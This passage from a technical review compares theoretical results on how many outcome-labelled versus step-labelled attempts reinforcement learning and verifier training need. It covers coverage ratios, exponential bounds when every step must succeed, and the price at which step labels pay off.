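In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia and colleagues analyse a learner that, like the one that receives counts, sees only totals. It has a fixed set of n attempts, each with H steps and a total reward R, and it assumes that R is the sum of the step rewards. From N candidate reward models, it picks the one whose summed step rewards have the smallest squared error against the observed totals. It can then use that model to fill in the missing step rewards and run any algorithm that expects them.

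The theorem covers totals between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated value of any policy is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) · √( C · log(N/δ) / n )

The number of attempts the learner needs to reduce the error to ε therefore grows as H³C/ε². This is polynomial in the number of steps, whereas the number needed with pass/fail labels in the puzzle doubles with every extra step.

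C measures how well the data cover the policy of interest. For any action in a given situation, divide how often that policy takes it by how often the policy that collected the data does. C is the largest such ratio. In the puzzle, a perfect policy always takes the right turning and random attempts take it half the time, so the ratio is 2 at every junction. For whole attempts the ratio is 2²⁰, because the perfect sequence makes up about a millionth of the random data. Many earlier analyses of learning from whole attempts depended on this larger ratio, but Jia and colleagues show that the smaller one is enough.

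The result is surprising because errors in a sum can cancel. A reward model might rate the choice at junction 3 too high by 0.5 and the choice at junction 7 too low by 0.5, and still predict the right total. But the data also contain attempts with the same choice at junction 3 and a different one at junction 7, and the model predicts the wrong total for those. If each situation appears often in the data, with many different beginnings and endings, large errors in rating individual choices will show up as wrong totals.

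### Advantages as step rewards

Jia and colleagues also prove that a trainer can safely use the advantage function of any policy as step rewards. As with rewards for progress, the advantages add up, on average, to the true reward minus a constant, even when they come from a policy other than the one being trained.

The chance of success after each step has no such guarantee. Suppose a policy can solve a problem in two ways. Guessing and checking succeeds 70% of the time, however carefully the policy does it. A proof by induction always succeeds if every line is right, but the policy that supplies the scores gets it wrong 80% of the time, so it always guesses and checks.

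| Route | Chance of success as reward | Advantage as reward |
|---|---|---|
| Guess, then check | 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Choose induction, then write it correctly | 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 | −0.5 + 0.8 = +0.3 |

Rewarding each step by its chance of success would favour guessing, even though the correct proof succeeds more often. Jia and colleagues construct a task in which the policy that maximises these rewards falls at least a third short of the true best policy. Using the share of successful rollouts directly as a step reward carries this risk.

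The guarantee for advantages weakens as the estimates become less accurate.

### The exact price of a single total

Jia and colleagues left open how large the polynomial factor is, and Ren and Xie (2026) determine it for summed rewards in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* Each step earns between 0 and 1, so totals run from 0 to H, and the label can be noisy as long as its average equals the true total. Their algorithm needs about H⁴C/ε² attempts to get within ε of the best policy, ignoring logarithmic factors, and they prove that no algorithm can do better in general.

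An earlier proof shows that learners that see a reward at every step need at least about H³/ε² attempts. Learning from a single total therefore takes H times as many attempts, or 20 times as many for a 20-step task. The ratio is the same if ε is the shortfall as a fraction of the highest possible total. The figures are then H²/ε² for a single total and H/ε² for a reward at every step.

The lower bound holds even for a simple chain with two options per step, no randomness in the environment and C no larger than 2, so poor data or an unpredictable environment cannot explain it. A rough calculation shows where H⁴ comes from. To tell apart two options whose rewards differ by Δ, a learner needs about (noise/Δ)² attempts. If it loses Δ at each of H steps, its total loss is ε = HΔ. A label on a scale from 0 to H can contain noise about as large as H, so the learner needs about (H/Δ)² = H⁴/ε² attempts.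 The count in the puzzle contains no noise, so 20 attempts are enough there.

Ren and Xie extend the result to preference pairs. The growth with H stays the same, but the constants depend on how reliably people or programs choose the better attempt.

### When every step must succeed

If the result is a product instead of a sum, the favourable picture disappears. Ren and Xie consider tasks that match the puzzle, in which an attempt scores 1 if all H steps succeed and 0 otherwise. They prove that for any learning method there is a hidden pattern of right choices for which the expected shortfall is at least

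¼ · (1 − n · 2^(1−H))

Getting the shortfall below 1/8 therefore takes more than 2^(H−2) attempts, or more than 262,144 for 20 steps. This is fewer than the 2²⁰ in the puzzle because the learner does not have to identify the pattern with certainty.

They also define a coefficient that measures how much information about the steps is lost in the final result. For two candidate accounts of which steps are right, it is the mean squared difference between their step rewards divided by the mean squared difference between the results they predict. In the puzzle, two accounts that disagree about one junction give that step different rewards on every attempt. Their counts also differ by 1 on every attempt, so the ratio for counts is 1. Their pass/fail results differ only on the two attempts in 1,048,576 that match one account or the other, so the ratio for pass/fail labels is 524,288. If the accounts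 disagree about all 20 junctions, the pass/fail ratio is about 10 million. Ren and Xie prove that the number of attempts needed to learn from results alone stays polynomial when this coefficient and a related one are small. This condition allows some rules for combining step rewards other than plain sums.

### How far back an outcome label reaches

In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from information theory, using an argument that applies equally to factory inspection. Suppose a trainer wants to know whether step t of an H-step attempt was good or bad. Just after step t, the two possibilities lead to different situations, and Δ² measures how different. Every later step blurs the difference, because good and bad situations sometimes lead to the same place. If at most a fraction η of the difference survives each later step, the number of outcome labels needed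 is at least

n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) · Δ²)

where ε is the total error the trainer will tolerate, meaning the chance of a false alarm plus the chance of a miss.

When a policy never repairs a mistake, η is its chance of getting a later step right. In the puzzle, η is 0.5 and the bound for step 1 grows as 2¹⁹, consistent with the earlier count. For a policy that gets 90% of steps right, η is 0.9.

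Emadi solves the formula for how many steps back from the end a given number of labels can reach. With η = 0.9 and Δ² = 0.1, a million outcome labels reach back about 110 steps, and doubling the number of labels adds only 6.6 steps. With η = 0.7, a million labels reach back about 32 steps.

Labels reach back fewer steps when a broken attempt can recover. Suppose that at each step a sound attempt has a 5% chance of going wrong and a broken one has a 5% chance of recovering. Then η is (1 − 2 × 0.05)² = 0.81, and a million labels reach back about 55 steps. Emadi tested the formula on simulated chains with a chosen η, and it fitted very closely. The tests did not measure η for a language model's reasoning.

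### A smaller gap for training verifiers

Guo (2026) states in the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* that training a verifier to judge n-step solutions requires n/ln n times as many examples with outcome labels as with step labels, provided that different models can reach the same answers by different intermediate steps. The ratio is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100.

The printed proof does not establish this ratio. Its upper bound on the error with step labels and its lower bound on the error with outcome labels depend on the number of steps and examples in nearly the same way, which implies a ratio close to 1. The thesis also calls 6.7 a measurement, but it is the formula's value for 20 steps. In experiments, Guo reports a ratio of 4.8 ± 0.3 on MATH problems whose solutions averaged 14.3 steps. The formula predicts 5.4 for that length, or 4.1 after allowing for wrong step labels.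 The experiments support a ratio of about five on those problems, but they don't establish how the ratio grows with the number of steps, because many other formulas would fit a measurement at one average length equally well.

### Seeing the steps without labels on them

All of these learners can read the steps of an attempt, whichever labels they get. In *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026) study a setting in which a model writes M tokens one at a time and the learner receives either the whole chain or only the last token. The learner is not told whether any token is right, and its goal is to predict the last token's probabilities to within an error ε.

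A learner that sees only the last token needs at most about M/ε times as many examples as one that sees full chains, if the learner with full chains has to meet a somewhat stricter error target. Some kinds of model come close to that limit. For a simple model whose next token depends on the previous d tokens, and chains of d² tokens, learning takes about d/ε examples with full chains and about d²/ε with last tokens alone. When d is 20, the gap is roughly 20-fold.

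Doron-Arad and colleagues also prove that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn this simple model from last tokens alone, but an efficient algorithm can learn it from full chains. The assumption is that no fast method can find which hidden subset of bits determines a noisy odd-or-even label. The theorems of Jia and colleagues and of Ren and Xie cover the number of attempts but not computing time, so a task could need few outcome labels in theory and still take too much computing time to learn from them in practice.

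### Why the results are compatible

| Result | What determines the outcome | Cost of having only outcome labels | For 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Sum of step rewards | At most a polynomial factor | No exact figure |
| Ren and Xie | Sum of step rewards | A factor of H | 20 times as many attempts |
| Ren and Xie | Every step must succeed | More than 2^(H−2) attempts | 262,144 attempts |
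| Emadi | The situation after the last step | A factor of 1/η^(H−t) for step t | 7.4 for step 1 if η = 0.9, 524,288 if η = 0.5 |
| Guo | Whether the solution reaches the right answer | A stated factor of n/ln n | 6.7 times as many examples |

Guo's ratio and the factor of H are both polynomial, so they fit within Jia and colleagues' bound. The exponential results come from settings that violate one of that theorem's assumptions.

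Emadi attributes the conflict to coverage, which becomes exponentially poor in long tasks. Ren and Xie get exponential growth even when C is at most 2. Both explanations are correct, because they describe the same obstacle. In the puzzle, a trainer can have a small C or a result that is the sum of rewards for the individual choices, but not both. If a situation records only which junction the learner has reached, C is 2, but the result is not such a sum. If a situation records every earlier choice, the result is a sum, since the last step can receive the whole reward and the others nothing. But random attempts then reach the one successful situation only once in 2²⁰ tries, so C is 2²⁰.

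Language models usually fit the second description, since the situation is all the text so far. Jia and colleagues note that step coverage then amounts to coverage of whole attempts. They say their stronger bounds suit settings such as robotics, where different routes lead to the same situation. A reward model may reduce this problem by recognising the same algebra slip in different wording. Ren and Xie mention weaker coverage conditions that depend on which differences a model can represent, but their theorems use the strict ratio.

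### Mathematics and agents that recover

Written proofs fit the assumption that every step must succeed, because one false line usually invalidates the proof. Competition problems with numerical answers fit it slightly less well, since wrong reasoning sometimes reaches the right number. The exponential bounds therefore apply to mathematics in principle. Outcome training is workable because a pretrained model already gets most steps right. At 90% accuracy per step, a 20-step solution succeeds about once in 8 attempts, but a 100-step solution only about once in 38,000.

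Agent tasks vary more. An agent in a simulated kitchen reaches the same situations by different routes, which gives good step coverage. If its task consists of separate errands that each earn part of the score, treating the score as a sum is also reasonable. The all-must-succeed model applies again when an agent can fail its task by deleting the only copy of a file.

Early mistakes are harder to detect from outcome labels when an agent can recover from them. Suppose that at each step an agent has a 10% chance of going off track and, once off track, a 30% chance of getting back. In a long run it ends on track, and so succeeds, about 75% of the time. An early mistake lowers the chance of success, but the effect is multiplied by 0.6 with each later step, so after ten steps it is only 0.6 percentage points. Detecting a difference that small from outcome labels would take tens of thousands of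 runs.

In this case, however, missing the early mistake does little harm, because the agent usually corrects it. In the puzzle, a right choice at junction 1 also raises the chance of success only slightly, from 0 to one in 524,288, but no attempt can succeed without it. An outcome label therefore gives almost no information about early steps in either case, but the learner needs that information only in the all-must-succeed case. Step labels should be most valuable on long tasks where mistakes are irreversible and the policy rarely succeeds.

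### The sixfold and eightfold gains

These theorems compare learners that receive different labels on attempts of the same kind. They don't predict the sixfold reduction in reinforcement-learning iterations or the eightfold reduction in synthetic examples, because the step scores in both experiments came from outcome checks alone.

The sixfold gain is a loss when measured in outcome checks, because building the verifier took roughly 19 times as many checks as the 10,000-iteration training run. The eightfold figure uses supervised fine-tuning as its baseline, so it does not compare step labels with outcome labels. Both figures are close to Guo's 6.7 and the 7.4 in the table, but this is probably a coincidence.

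The theory suggests that such gains should shrink when the policy rarely succeeds. In the puzzle, a learner that restarts after ten right choices still succeeds only once in 1,024 rollouts, so eight rollouts would nearly always give those choices a negative label. A policy that gets 90% of choices right succeeds from the same point 35% of the time. Step labels computed from rollouts should therefore help most when the policy already solves a fair share of problems. On tasks where it almost never succeeds, only a label from someone who can judge the step directly adds much.

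### How much a step label may cost

Suppose that generating an attempt and checking its result costs c, that a step label costs p more, and that a trainer with only outcome labels needs k times as many attempts. Step labels are cheaper as long as c + p is less than kc, so the highest price worth paying is

p = (k − 1) · c

For a 20-step task with summed rewards, k is 20, and a step label may cost up to 19 times as much as an attempt with its outcome check. If k is instead 4.8, the ratio Guo measured, the limit is 3.8 times.

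Expert labels often cost far more than that. At an assumed wage of $60 an hour, a step label costs $27 if it takes 27 minutes, the average time the Who&When annotators spent per run. If a short mathematics attempt costs one cent to generate and check, expert labels pay off only when k exceeds 2,700. If a long agent run costs $1, they pay off when k exceeds 28. A 50-step task with summed rewards would meet that second threshold.

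A trainer can also check an attempt at a few points instead of at every step. Emadi shows that m evenly spaced checks, each costing p, bring the total cost to at least

(c + m·p) · (1 − ε)² / (η^g · Δ²)

where g is the longest gap between checks, H/(m + 1) rounded up. More checks raise the cost of each attempt in proportion, but cut the number of attempts exponentially. The table uses this formula to find the highest price at which checking can still beat outcome labels alone, for a policy that never repairs its mistakes.

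| Task | Evenly spaced checks | Highest price per check, in multiples of c |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps, each right 50% of the time | 9 | about 29,000 |
| 20 steps, each right 90% of the time | 1 | 1.9 |
| 100 steps, each right 90% of the time | 9 | about 1,460 |

In the second row, outcome labels alone give a factor of 1/0.9²⁰, or 8.2. One check in the middle gives 1/0.9¹⁰, or 2.9, multiplied by 1 + p/c, so the two are equal when p is 1.9 times c. The formula gives minimum costs, so the break-even prices are only approximate. Even so, whether the same kind of check is worth its price depends on the length of the task and the skill of the policy.

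Wrong step labels lower the highest price worth paying for them. By Guo's calculation, if a fraction q of right-or-wrong step labels are flipped at random, the advantage k is multiplied by (1 − 2q)². If one label in five is wrong, a k of 6.7 falls to 2.4, and the highest acceptable price falls from 5.7 to 1.4 times c. If three in ten are wrong, k falls to 1.1 and the highest acceptable price is close to zero.

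When no program can check the result, as with most proofs, marking the first error takes little more work than giving an outcome label, so step labels are worth collecting even if k is only slightly above 1.
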